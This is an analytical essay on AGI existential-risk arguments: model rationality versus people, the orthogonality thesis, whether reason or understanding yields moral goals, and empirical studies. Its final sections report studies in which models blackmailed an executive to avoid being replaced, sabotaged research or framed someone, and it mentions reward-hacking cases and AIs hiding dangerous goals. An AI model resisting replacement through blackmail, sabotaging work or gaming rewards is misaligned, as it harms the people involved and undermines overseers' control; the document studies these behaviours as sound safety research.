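Random errors cause accidents, but people can often catch them by repeating the work. If a system errs 10% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three attempts will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. Hägele and colleagues found that combining answers reduced variance but left bias unchanged. A system that consistently pursues a bad goal will give the same harmful answer all three times. It may also keep working towards that goal after a setback, whereas an erratic system is as likely to undo its progress as to add to it.

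Accidents can still be catastrophic, because averaging several attempts isn't possible for irreversible actions such as launching a missile. A system with a 0.1% chance of an irreversible error in each decision has about a 63% chance of making at least one in 1,000 decisions.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a bad goal consistently. But their tasks mostly had clear right answers, and they warn that if developers train a system towards a badly specified goal, systematic error could dominate as the system becomes more capable.

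### Comparisons with people

Premise 2 is about whether an AGI would be more rational than people, so the most relevant tests give people and machines the same problems. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models and 360 Americans the same choices between gambles. They correlated each pattern of choices with that of an ideal agent who always chooses the option with the highest average payoff. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match.

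| | Correlation with the ideal agent |
|---|---|
| Leading reasoning models | 0.86 to 1 |
| Leading conversational models | below 0.5 |
| People | 0.14 |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, barely changed their choices when the researchers reordered the gambles or described them as losses. Conversational models were much more sensitive to both changes than people were. The experiment suggests that most of the difference between the two kinds of model came from training in mathematical reasoning.

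The human score is lower than it would be for ordinary decisions, because the study used only three basic pairs of gambles, similar to classic ones on which people depart from the ideal. When given a list of past results instead of stated probabilities, people moved towards the ideal while the leading models moved away from it, though most reasoning models moved only modestly. Real dangers rarely come with stated probabilities, so the test with past results is closer to the judgements that matter for existential risk.

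A rational agent also need not maximise its average payoff. Someone who prefers a certain $500 to an even chance of $1,000 can have coherent preferences. An agent that does maximise its average payoff, and values a civilisation in proportion to its size, would accept a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the civilisation and a 49% chance of destroying it. The bet is worth 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 times the present civilisation. If the agent accepts ten such bets in a row, civilisation has about a 0.1% chance of surviving.

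Among an earlier set of models, the more advanced ones were more rational in their beliefs but not in their preferences. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models classic questions from psychology and compared their answers with those of most human participants. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten questions about beliefs rationally, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five rationally and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro two. On six questions about preferences, more advanced models answered more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four, and the older Claude 2 to one.

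A pair of preference questions illustrates the human error. People who have just received $1,000 tend to prefer another $500 for certain to an even chance of another $1,000. But people who have just received $2,000 tend to prefer an even chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $500, even though both questions offer the same choice between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Bini and colleagues found that telling a model to act as a rational investor reduced such biases only modestly.

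*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier ones made on classic tests of bias. This may reflect better reasoning, but the problems are famous and may have been in the models' training data. Ge and colleagues changed the wording and numbers in their test problems to reduce this risk.

More reasoning doesn't remove every bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested for six biases, including anchoring and a reluctance to abandon a failing course of action, using 30 short scenarios and 12,350 requests to models from four families. Reasoning models were no less biased than similar models without the extra reasoning. Their estimated bias was slightly higher, but chance could easily explain the difference. Calculation helps with gambles that have stated odds but may not help with a story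 about a failing project, which could be why these results differ from those of Ge and colleagues.

Comparisons with people also vary by task. According to *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), past studies found language models more consistent than people in gambling tasks, but more impatient for rewards and more easily influenced by how a choice is presented. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models responded to the economic content of a choice as textbook rational agents would, but they also reacted to irrelevant features, enough to change how they ranked investments. An adviser whose recommendation depends on the layout of the question could be dangerous in a crisis, when officials have little time to ask the question in several ways.

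### From benchmark scores to high-stakes decisions

People judging premise 2 often mistakenly infer from benchmark scores, which are results on standard sets of test questions, that a system would be rational in high-stakes decisions. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, divided budgets between two goods. It scored above 0.997 on a consistency index with a maximum of 1, and outperformed people in comparable experiments. Few people would take that score as evidence that GPT-3.5 should have handled a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis. The index measures whether choices contradict one another, not whether they are sensible, so a shopper who always spent everything on the first good would score a perfect 1.

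Such scores can also be fragile. The same source mentions a later study in which giving models a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made their choices much less consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also warns that results from such tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

A low average error rate can also hide a high error rate in the cases that matter most. Suppose people make the wrong decision 5% of the time in both routine cases and crises, while a machine errs in 1% of routine cases and 30% of crises. On a benchmark where 99% of the questions are routine, the machine's error rate is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 30%, or about 1.3%. That is about a quarter of the human rate, even though the machine is six times as likely as people to err in a crisis.

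A fairer test would give people and the machine the same incomplete and partly false information about an unfamiliar danger, and would count severe errors separately from minor ones. It would also have to compare the machine with the institutions that make decisions about such dangers, because a government can draw on advisers, rules and second opinions that a lone volunteer lacks. The test would have to use simulations or less serious decisions, since nobody can collect a long record of choices that risked human extinction.

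## Whether reason alone leads an agent to moral goals

An AGI could excel at forecasting and planning and still have goals that are bad for people. Its designers might prevent this by giving it good goals, but some philosophers hope for an easier way. If an agent can use reason to judge goals and not only plans, an AGI that reasons well enough might arrive at moral goals whatever its designers intended. Premise 3, that the AGI's goals or interests would lead it to spare humans, would then follow largely from its rationality.

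### Kant, Hume and the "morality explosion"

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers wrote about an intelligence explosion, in which machines repeatedly design more intelligent machines until the newest are far more capable than people. He wrote that what those machines would value depends partly on an eighteenth-century disagreement between David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume thought that values are independent of reason, so a perfectly rational agent could value anything. Kant thought that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would also be fully moral.

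If Kant was right, and if more intelligent machines are also more rational, an intelligence explosion would bring what Chalmers called a "morality explosion". The machines would surpass people morally as well as intellectually, and would presumably be benign. If Hume was right, they would only become better at pursuing whatever goals they already had.

Chalmers leaned towards Hume but said he couldn't be certain. He also saw three gaps in the Kantian argument. Intelligence might increase without rationality increasing too. Kant's idea of rationality might already include morality, so we would need to know that a machine was moral before we could tell that it was rational in Kant's sense. And intelligence might influence an agent's values without improving them. Chalmers noted that even if Kant was right, designers would have less control over how a machine turned out, because a machine that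 judges values by reason may reject the ones they gave it.

Some of Kant's followers, including the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, have tried to derive morality from consistency. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) describes their view as the idea that an agent becomes ethical simply by seeking a consistent policy for acting in the world. If intelligence also required consistency, every superintelligence would be ethical. Petersen considers this argument too controversial to rely on. He cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's reply to Korsgaard that a thoroughly consistent Caligula could set out to maximise suffering.

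### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the usual reply to people who expect intelligent machines to be good, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, a superintelligence could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on an island, calculating the digits of pi or making as many paperclips as possible. "More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

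Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality. Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays is therefore no exception to the orthogonality thesis, even if his preference is irrational. Bostrom chose this concept, which is narrower than rationality, to help predict what different systems would do. A system can be very powerful even if philosophers rightly call its goals irrational.

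The thesis also doesn't depend on Hume's view that a belief, such as the belief that stealing is wrong, can't move anyone to act unless they have a suitable desire. Bostrom points out that the thesis could still be true if some beliefs motivate by themselves, because a strong enough desire might override them, or a highly intelligent agent might never form them. A machine might also work so differently from a human mind that it has nothing resembling beliefs and desires.

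In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defended a slightly narrower version of the thesis by considering what kinds of agent could exist and which of them people could build. He left aside the debate over moral truth because it is contentious and observation can't currently settle it. He also excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that the agent would need 20 years to check what they were.

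One of his arguments uses AIXI, a theoretical design for an agent that collects as much reward as possible, whatever the reward depends on. No real computer could run it. But suppose an agent with AIXI's unlimited resources tried to design a smaller AI that could exist in the real world and would pursue the same goal. Anyone who denies that a highly capable AI with that goal could exist has to claim that even this designer would fail.

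Armstrong also argues from the variety of human goals. Very intelligent scientists have included humanitarians such as Charles Darwin, but also Shirō Ishii, who led lethal experiments on prisoners in the Second World War. Armstrong reasons that if people can build a human-level AI, they can probably build one with any goal that some human has had.

Another of his arguments concerns the proposal to use an AGI only as an adviser. He defines an oracle as a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world, including what different actions would lead to. Someone could connect an oracle to a less intelligent system with a bad goal. That system would ask which action best served its goal and then take it, so the two together would be a superintelligent agent with a bad goal. Anyone who thinks that people could build an oracle therefore has to accept that great intelligence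 can serve bad goals. An oracle with morals of its own might refuse to answer, but it would then be deciding which human plans to support.

Armstrong finds it implausible that every superintelligence people design would converge on the same few goals. Designers who wanted other goals would try to prevent this, and they would all have to fail. He quotes an online commenter who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

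These arguments are about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that readers will naturally take Armstrong to mean that high intelligence is about equally likely to go with any set of motivations. It also objects that he argues only against an extreme form of convergence, although Armstrong thought his reasoning also counted, more weakly, against milder forms.

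The orthogonality thesis only rules out the idea that intelligence guarantees good goals, so it is a mistake to treat it as an estimate of how dangerous AGI is likely to be. Suppose developers could build any of 1,000 AGIs, and 999 would protect people while one would turn everything into paperclips. The thesis would be true, but premise 3 would still be fairly safe.

Existing training methods give some idea of which goals an AGI is likely to have. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung points out that developers train most leading systems partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. This method can make a system excellent at earning almost any reward they specify. Some programs that play video games, for example, have become very good at collecting points by moving in circles indefinitely, though this serves no other purpose. Dung leaves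 open whether a wide variety of rewards could also produce the broad real-world abilities of a superintelligence. If not, an AGI would have fewer possible goals than the orthogonality thesis suggests, but they still wouldn't have to be moral.

### Four conditions

Reason would lead an AGI to goals that protect people only if several controversial claims were all true. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) identifies three: that there is a true morality, that an AGI could come to know it, and that this knowledge would motivate the AGI to act on it. He calls the combination a "Tall Order". He adds that whether this would save humanity depends on what the true morality implies about human extinction, which is a fourth condition.

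- **Truth:** some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Philosophers call this view moral realism.
- **Knowledge:** any sufficiently intelligent agent would learn those truths.
- **Motivation:** knowing them would move the agent to act on them. The corresponding view in philosophy is moral internalism.
- **Survival:** the true morality favours keeping humans alive and in charge.

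The truth condition has considerable support among specialists. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of philosophers who study the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Few current philosophers think that moral truths exist but nobody can know them, so the knowledge condition is also fairly respectable if the truth condition holds.

It is more doubtful that reason would also motivate an AI to act morally. Häggström imagines a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. It might work out that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments or reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. But if killing everyone also improved its chances of winning, it would have no reason to care about either objection. Dung similarly argues that a superintelligence could give the best answers to moral questions, and write excellent papers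 on ethics, without wanting to do what is right. Language models already discuss morality fluently, but this is evidence about what they know and doesn't settle what motivates them. People who test premise 3 by asking a machine moral questions often overlook this distinction.

The strong form of moral internalism holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. In the same survey, only about 41% of the specialists accepted or leaned towards internalism. Many philosophers prefer a weaker version that applies only to people who meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal, which a machine might not meet.

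Dung argues that even the strong version would not make a superintelligence safe. He considers amoralists, people who understand morality very well in theory but don't care about it. Strong internalists can accept that such a person could teach moral philosophy. They deny only that the person makes genuine moral judgements, perhaps because the person uses words like "ought" without fully meaning them. A machine could likewise say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. A strong internalist would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but it would still have killed everyone.

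The survival condition receives less attention, perhaps because people tend to assume that a perfectly moral being would be kind to them. Häggström discusses a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* about hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. If that view were true, a perfectly moral machine would have strong reasons to turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are inefficient at producing pleasure, so the machine would convert them as well. Bostrom suggested that designers who could choose a machine's values could compromise by setting aside the Milky Way for humans and allowing hedonium almost everywhere else. But they couldn't impose that compromise on a machine that acted on the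 true morality regardless of its design.

Müller and Cannon accept that ending the human species might turn out to be the most ethical course, but doubt that anyone should then call it a risk. In this comparison, though, human extinction counts as an existential catastrophe even if a moral argument favours it. Human survival might not be enough to avoid such a catastrophe, because a machine that cared deeply about human welfare might conclude that people would do better under its permanent control, which would disempower them.

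### Putting the conditions together

If, for illustration, each condition has a probability of 0.5 and the conditions are independent, the probability that truth, knowledge and motivation all hold is 0.5³ = 0.125. Requiring survival as well halves it to 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, or about 6%.

However, the truth, knowledge and motivation conditions are probably not independent. An agent can't learn moral truths if there are none. Strong internalism also connects knowledge with motivation, because it holds that an agent that isn't moved to act hasn't made a moral judgement. This makes the motivation condition easy to satisfy but the knowledge condition correspondingly harder.

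The survey shows how much such connections can matter. If accepting realism and accepting internalism were independent, about 27% of the specialists would accept both (0.65 × 0.41). The two totals alone allow an overlap anywhere from about 7% to 41%. Dung says that realists are more likely than other philosophers to reject internalism, which suggests an overlap below 27%. A plausible reason is that if moral truths are independent of anyone's feelings, like facts about geology, it is easy to imagine knowing them and not caring. The share of philosophers who hold a view isn't the probability that the view is true.

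A better calculation uses the probability of each condition given that the earlier ones hold. The figures below are invented to show how much the result can change.

| | Independent | Hopeful | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Knowledge, given truth | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Motivation, given both | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Survival, given all three | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.0625 | 0.189 | 0.045 |

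None of these totals is the probability that humanity survives an AGI. Even if reason alone doesn't lead an AGI to moral goals, its designers may still give it goals that protect people, or it may have other reasons to spare them. Häggström concludes only that the possibility of a tall order lowers the risk from AI without removing it.

Even that conclusion depends on the survival condition. Suppose that designers acting alone have a 60% chance of giving an AGI goals that protect people, and take the independent probabilities of 0.5. With probability 0.125, the system adopts the true morality whatever its designers did, and half the time this protects humans. With probability 0.875, the design decides the matter. The total chance of protective goals is

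0.0625 + 0.875 × 0.6 = 0.5875,

which is slightly worse than 60%. If the designers' chance of success is only 20%, the same calculation gives about 24%, so the pull of morality helps. In this example, it helps when the true morality is more likely to protect humans than the designers are. This is the loss of control that Chalmers described, and it means that careful designers have less to gain from Kant being right than careless ones do.

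### Goals that a system has to learn

Petersen makes the most developed case for optimism, and tries to use assumptions that Bostrom already accepts. He begins with the difficulty of stating a goal exactly. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips made after there is no paper left to clip. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so a system with a complex goal will have to learn what the goal is.

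Petersen proposes that a system could correct its final goal by using overall coherence as its standard. The system would look for the version of the goal that fits best with its other aims and with its beliefs about the world, which requires more than consistent preferences. Learning requires a standard for telling better answers from worse ones, and any such standard might seem to be the system's real final goal. Petersen argues that coherence avoids this problem because it is too formal to be a goal.

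Coherence must also extend over time. Petersen uses an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, who imagined a woman called Hortense with Parfit's strange preference. Hortense books painful operations for Tuesdays to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when Tuesday arrives and will cancel, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks her final goals change twice a week. Bostrom argues that agents normally have an instrumental reason to keep their final goals, since they are more likely to achieve a goal if they keep pursuing it. If so, Hortense is instrumentally irrational, and the line between irrational goals and irrational planning is less clear than Bostrom needs it to be.

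Petersen then extends this concern for one's future self to other people. Software can copy and divide itself, so there may be no fact about which later system is the one that made a plan. An AI that coordinates its goals with those of its future copies would therefore find no sharp boundary between itself and others. Petersen argues that it would also take its designers' goals into account. To decide what counts as a paperclip, it would consider why they wanted paperclips, and it would aim to make useful ones. Since it would find no sharp boundary between its designers' goals and other people's either, it would end up looking for a coherent set of goals that took everyone's into account. Petersen thinks that looking for such a set is plausibly the same thing as ethical reasoning.

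He put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He made an exception for the case where someone could specify a simple goal exactly, such as making as many exact copies of one paperclip as possible. The system would then have nothing to learn about its goal, and he wrote that "we would still be in serious trouble".

The claim that a machine would come to share its designers' aims by learning about them is hard to accept. Many people use contraception even though they know that natural selection gave them sexual desire because it led to reproduction. A machine could understand why its designers wanted paperclips and still want useless ones. Hortense's example does little to support the claim, because her trouble comes from a preference that changes depending on the day. A machine that wants the same thing every day has no such conflict with its future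 self.

Even if the machine weighed everyone's goals, the result might not favour humans. Suppose it made a trillion copies of itself and gave each copy's goals as much weight as a person's. The goals of eight billion humans would then have less than 1% of the total weight. Petersen's argument therefore also needs the survival condition, or at least a way of combining goals that doesn't let copies' goals outweigh people's.

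### Whether a reflective mind would keep a bad goal

Müller and Cannon are similarly hopeful. They object that the usual argument for AI risk switches between general intelligence, which includes reflecting on goals, and instrumental intelligence, which doesn't. They point out that people reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised ones. Someone brought up to care only about making paperclips could come to see that there are better things to do. A superintelligence surpasses people in virtually every domain, so it should be able to do the same.

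Häggström agrees that an AGI could reflect on its final goal and thinks that it sometimes would, but he expects it to revise that goal only rarely. Suppose a machine whose goal is to maximise paperclips considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It would judge "better" by the number of paperclips, because maximising them is still its goal. Keeping that goal will usually produce more paperclips, so the machine keeps it.

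He makes an exception for some bargains and threats. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy the first machine and its paperclips unless it adopted the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offer to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. Agreeing would produce more paperclips than refusing, so the first machine would rewrite its goal.

Müller and Cannon also ask why a machine clever enough to think of robbing a bank to win a game of Go would never think that killing people is bad. Häggström replies that it could consider the idea but might judge it false. To a machine that measures everything by games won, "killing all humans has negative utility" means that killing them would lead to fewer wins, which may be untrue. Greater intelligence helps an agent reject false statements as well as accept true ones. On this view, all the reasoning the risk argument requires is instrumental,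 so the argument doesn't switch between two senses of intelligence.

This reply answers the charge of invalidity better than it answers the underlying worry. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the machine couldn't rise above its narrow outlook, Häggström said that the goal of a machine that did so would never have been simply to maximise paperclips, but to make them until it found something worthier. That protects the thesis by redescribing the machine, but leaves open which kind of machine developers will build. Häggström admits that his argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a stable goal of maximising paperclips is possible, and that assumption would be false if his conditions about truth, knowledge and motivation were met.

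Häggström suggests that people change their aims partly because they lack a clear view of their final goals, if they have any. Dung adds that a machine's final goal might resemble the human drives for food and oxygen, which people don't give up after thinking about them. If either is right, a person's change of career or religion is weak evidence that a machine would abandon the goal its training centred on.

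The physicist David Deutsch is more optimistic, holding that a mind able to criticise its own ideas can also correct its goals. This is plausible for goals that rest on factual mistakes. Someone who wants to punish witches for causing disease may stop wanting to after learning its real cause. In such cases, better reasoning would make an agent less dangerous without any special moral insight.

It is less clear how criticism would correct a goal that doesn't rest on a mistake. The physicists who underestimated the Castle Bravo test learned of their mistake when they measured the explosion. No measurement would lead a paperclip maximiser to give up its goal unless moral truths exist and discovering them would motivate it. Deutsch's view therefore either covers only some bad goals or depends on the truth, knowledge and motivation conditions. A powerful AGI would also have to correct its goals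 before it destroyed humanity, and moral correction can be slow. Human societies kept slaves for thousands of years before most people condemned slavery.

### Values learned from human writing

A newer argument for optimism is that large language models absorb human values along with human knowledge as they learn statistical patterns from human writing. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis therefore doesn't apply to these models. Heylighen also thinks that intelligence needs such values to recognise what is relevant.

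Heylighen argues that a superintelligence that maximises a precisely defined utility function, without values to narrow its search, can't exist. His reason is the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts and consequences matter to a decision. In realistic situations, so many variables interact that no physical computer could examine every possible outcome, so such a system could never finish its calculations. He concludes that the standard prediction that it would seek survival and resources therefore fails too.

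An agent can pursue a bad goal using shortcuts and good guesses, even though the frame problem is a good objection to the idea of an AGI calculating expected utility exactly. Criminals and conquerors have the same computational limits as everyone else, yet they know which facts are relevant to their plans. A model could learn from human writing how people pay attention to what matters for a purpose, and then use that skill for a harmful purpose.

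Heylighen had earlier suggested that a lack of values might slow an intelligence explosion, because values require a rich environment. In *The Singularity*, a reply to commentators on his 2010 article, Chalmers answered that this worry wouldn't apply to an AI with such an environment. Human writing may now provide part of that environment, which helps Heylighen's case that capable systems will have values. But human writing also records cruelty and fanaticism, so he needs a further argument about which values will govern a model's behaviour.

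He also argues that language models have no goals of their own. Living things evolved to keep themselves alive, and their values began with that need. An animal that spits out a bitter berry, for example, avoids a possible poison. A language model has no such history and takes its goals from users' prompts. This would be a reason not to expect a model to seek power for itself, but users could still give it bad goals. Further training may also give a model a drive for survival. Dung notes that developers use reinforcement learning on commercial language models after the models have learned from text, and he thinks such rewards may determine a system's final goals.

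If Heylighen is right, a model's values depend on the texts it learned from. A model trained on different texts could reason equally well and value different things, so his argument offers little support for Kant. Heylighen doesn't think absorbing human values is enough, and he sees the real challenge as making sure that language models intelligently apply the ethical values they have learned.

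## Whether understanding human values makes a system act on them

A weaker version of premise 3 doesn't assume that moral truths exist. An AGI able to cause a catastrophe would have to understand the world very well, including what people mean. If someone asked it to cure cancer, it would know that they didn't want it to kill the patients. It might still be dangerous in other ways, but it wouldn't destroy humanity by taking an instruction too literally.

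### Pinker's argument

The psychologist Steven Pinker made this argument in *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018). He was responding to stories in which an AI pursues a harmless goal without regard for anything else. For example, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, and one told to make people happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip.

Pinker called such stories self-refuting. They assume that engineers brilliant enough to design an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and that an AI able to work out how to rewire brains would make "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". Pinker argued that intelligence includes the ability to balance conflicting goals and to interpret what a speaker intends, and that a robot would respond to "kill the light" by shooting it only in a comedy.

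This is persuasive if the system is trying to do what the speaker wants. But Pinker gives a reason to doubt that assumption in the same article, where he argues that a clever machine need not want to dominate people. Intelligence finds the means to a goal, he writes, and "being smart is not the same as wanting something". By the same reasoning, a machine could work out exactly what a speaker intends and not want to do it.

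### Replies from Russell and Bengio

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), answered a similar argument from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks thought that any program smart enough to subvert human society to achieve goals people gave it would also understand the problems it was causing them. Russell replied that the machine might understand those problems very well. If its best plan causes problems for people, its goals must have left out something those people value, so it has no reason to count the damage against the plan.

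Suppose a machine divides ten units of resources between medical research and everything else people need, and people's welfare equals the two amounts multiplied together. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. A machine that aims only to maximize research puts all ten units into it, and welfare falls to 10 × 0 = 0. The machine could know the formula for welfare and still do this, because it isn't trying to increase welfare.

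Pinker and Russell debated the point in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). Pinker accepted that a powerful system with a single goal would be a menace, but called such a system "self-evidently unintelligent". Russell objected that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean behaving as people would wish. An intelligent machine is safe by that definition, but the definition includes no method for building one.

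Russell also didn't think that giving the machine more goals would solve the problem. The goals would still combine into one ranking of possible futures, and designers will always forget something. He said that lists of human values don't include the colour of the sky, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

Pinker also expected engineers to test a system before giving it power. Russell pointed out that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed a flaw in its arithmetic. He also recalled Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, saying that only someone extremely stupid would deploy a powerful system worldwide with the wrong objective. When Russell asked why Facebook had stopped choosing content to maximise clicks, LeCun answered that maximising clicks had been the wrong objective.

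The Facebook case is good evidence that capable engineers make this mistake. It is little evidence about machines that understand people, because such algorithms, as Russell himself noted, don't even know that humans exist. He also didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because he expected early warnings.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio draws the same distinction as Russell, writing in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that even an AI that understands what people want may not do it. His later essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* explains how a safety rule might fail. Developers give an AI a main goal and a rule, written in ordinary language, about what it must not do. There is no problem if the AI can easily reach the goal while obeying every interpretation of the rule. If it can't, it may look for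 an interpretation that satisfies the letter of the rule but not its spirit, as corporate lawyers do with laws that limit profits.

Lawyers who find loopholes usually know what the law is for. They use that understanding to get around its purpose, because their job is to serve the client. An AGI that understood human values better than any lawyer could also be better at finding loopholes, unless following the spirit of the rules was one of its goals.

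### Moral understanding in language models

Russell was criticising machines that pursue a fixed objective. A language model fits that description less well, because it takes instructions in ordinary words and interprets them using what it has learned from human writing. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that language models show a high degree of moral understanding and are therefore much less likely to exploit a badly stated goal.

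In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) uses their point in a wider critique of the idea that AI will seek power over humanity. He accepts that AI systems will often be misaligned, meaning their goals will conflict with what people want or need. But a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned without being a threat. A catastrophe requires a system that gives far too little weight to people losing control of their future, or so much weight to something else that this loss hardly counts.

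The usual examples of misalignment are much milder. Researchers rewarded one program for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, then began collecting keys for their own sake and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems. A model trained on text about nearly every subject can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake.

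Thorstad borrowed an example from Russell, in which an AI gives everyone tumours to test treatments on them, because its goal is to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with only that goal. The response listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours to speed up its research, the answer was no, on the grounds that its goal would be to end suffering and save lives, "not to create unnecessary harm".

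The answer is evidence that the model doesn't misinterpret the instruction in the way the story requires. Thorstad told it to care only about speed, but its answer still treated helping people as the purpose of curing cancer. If future AGIs receive their goals in words and interpret them this well, accidents like "kill the light" should be rare.

The model's answer is much weaker evidence of what it would do. Thorstad's question described the atrocity, so the model only had to reject it and didn't have to notice the problem in a plan of its own. The model also gave up nothing by refusing, since it had no laboratory, no deadline and no cure within reach. A system whose only goal was curing cancer might give the same answer to avoid alarming anyone, and Thorstad acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that a system with dangerous goals would have a reason to hide them.

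The key-collecting program also had a problem that Thorstad's reply doesn't address. Nobody explained the aim of the game to it in words. It learned from rewards, and during training, collecting keys usually coincided with earning rewards. Developers also use rewards to train language models, so a model that can explain a rule that someone states may still have learned to follow a different one.

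### Models that named the objection and went ahead

Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested how models behave when they can act, in *Agentic Misalignment*, a study from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They gave 16 models from several developers control of email accounts at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model's instructions gave it the goal of advancing American interests. It then read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had a different goal, and that the same executive was having an affair. Nobody told the model to use blackmail. Several models did so in most runs, including these:

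| Model | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

The models generally acknowledged the ethical problem in their written reasoning. Grok 3 Beta, for example, called blackmail risky and unethical, then decided it might still be the most effective way to prevent the shutdown. Explicit instructions not to endanger people or exploit their private lives made blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it. In a control version with no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals, the models didn't blackmail anyone.

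The scenarios were highly artificial. They put the affair and the shutdown together in a handful of emails and left the model few other ways to protect its goal. Anyone who has read much fiction would expect the affair to matter later. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged these problems and knew of no such behaviour in real use. The percentages therefore don't measure how often a model would blackmail an actual employer.

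Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This suggests that the model hadn't simply recognised the test and played along, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its behaviour.

A later Anthropic study, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), supports a different version of the criticism. It suggests that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The model presumably had the same knowledge of ethics under either name, but its safety training had shaped the character called Claude.

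Even if this explanation is correct, the weaker version of premise 3 still fails. It predicts that a system clever enough to see why people would object to a plan won't carry it out, but some of these models stated the objection and went ahead anyway. A system acting out a story would still do damage if it controlled real equipment.

### Training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues trace the behaviour mainly to a gap in training. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all its safety examples were conversations in which the model had no tools. The good behaviour it learned there didn't carry over reliably to tasks in which it could send emails or change files. Repeating that kind of training on a smaller model reduced the misbehaviour only slightly, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work. The gap is a reason for caution about Thorstad's cancer question,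 which he also asked in a conversation without tools.

The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways and measured how often it committed blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The figures are averages over the three tests.

| Extra training | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI not taking the harmful option | 15% |
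| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its ethics and values | about 3% |
| A larger set of the examples with reasons | about 1% |

Every example in the second row showed the AI behaving well in a situation very similar to the tests. These examples still had little effect, while the explanations had a much larger one.

Another set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, worked as well as the largest set in the table with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The AI never has to resist temptation in these examples. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The result depended on the quality of the advice. Before the training, Claude Sonnet 4 itself rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and when the researchers skipped that step, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose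 to 19%.

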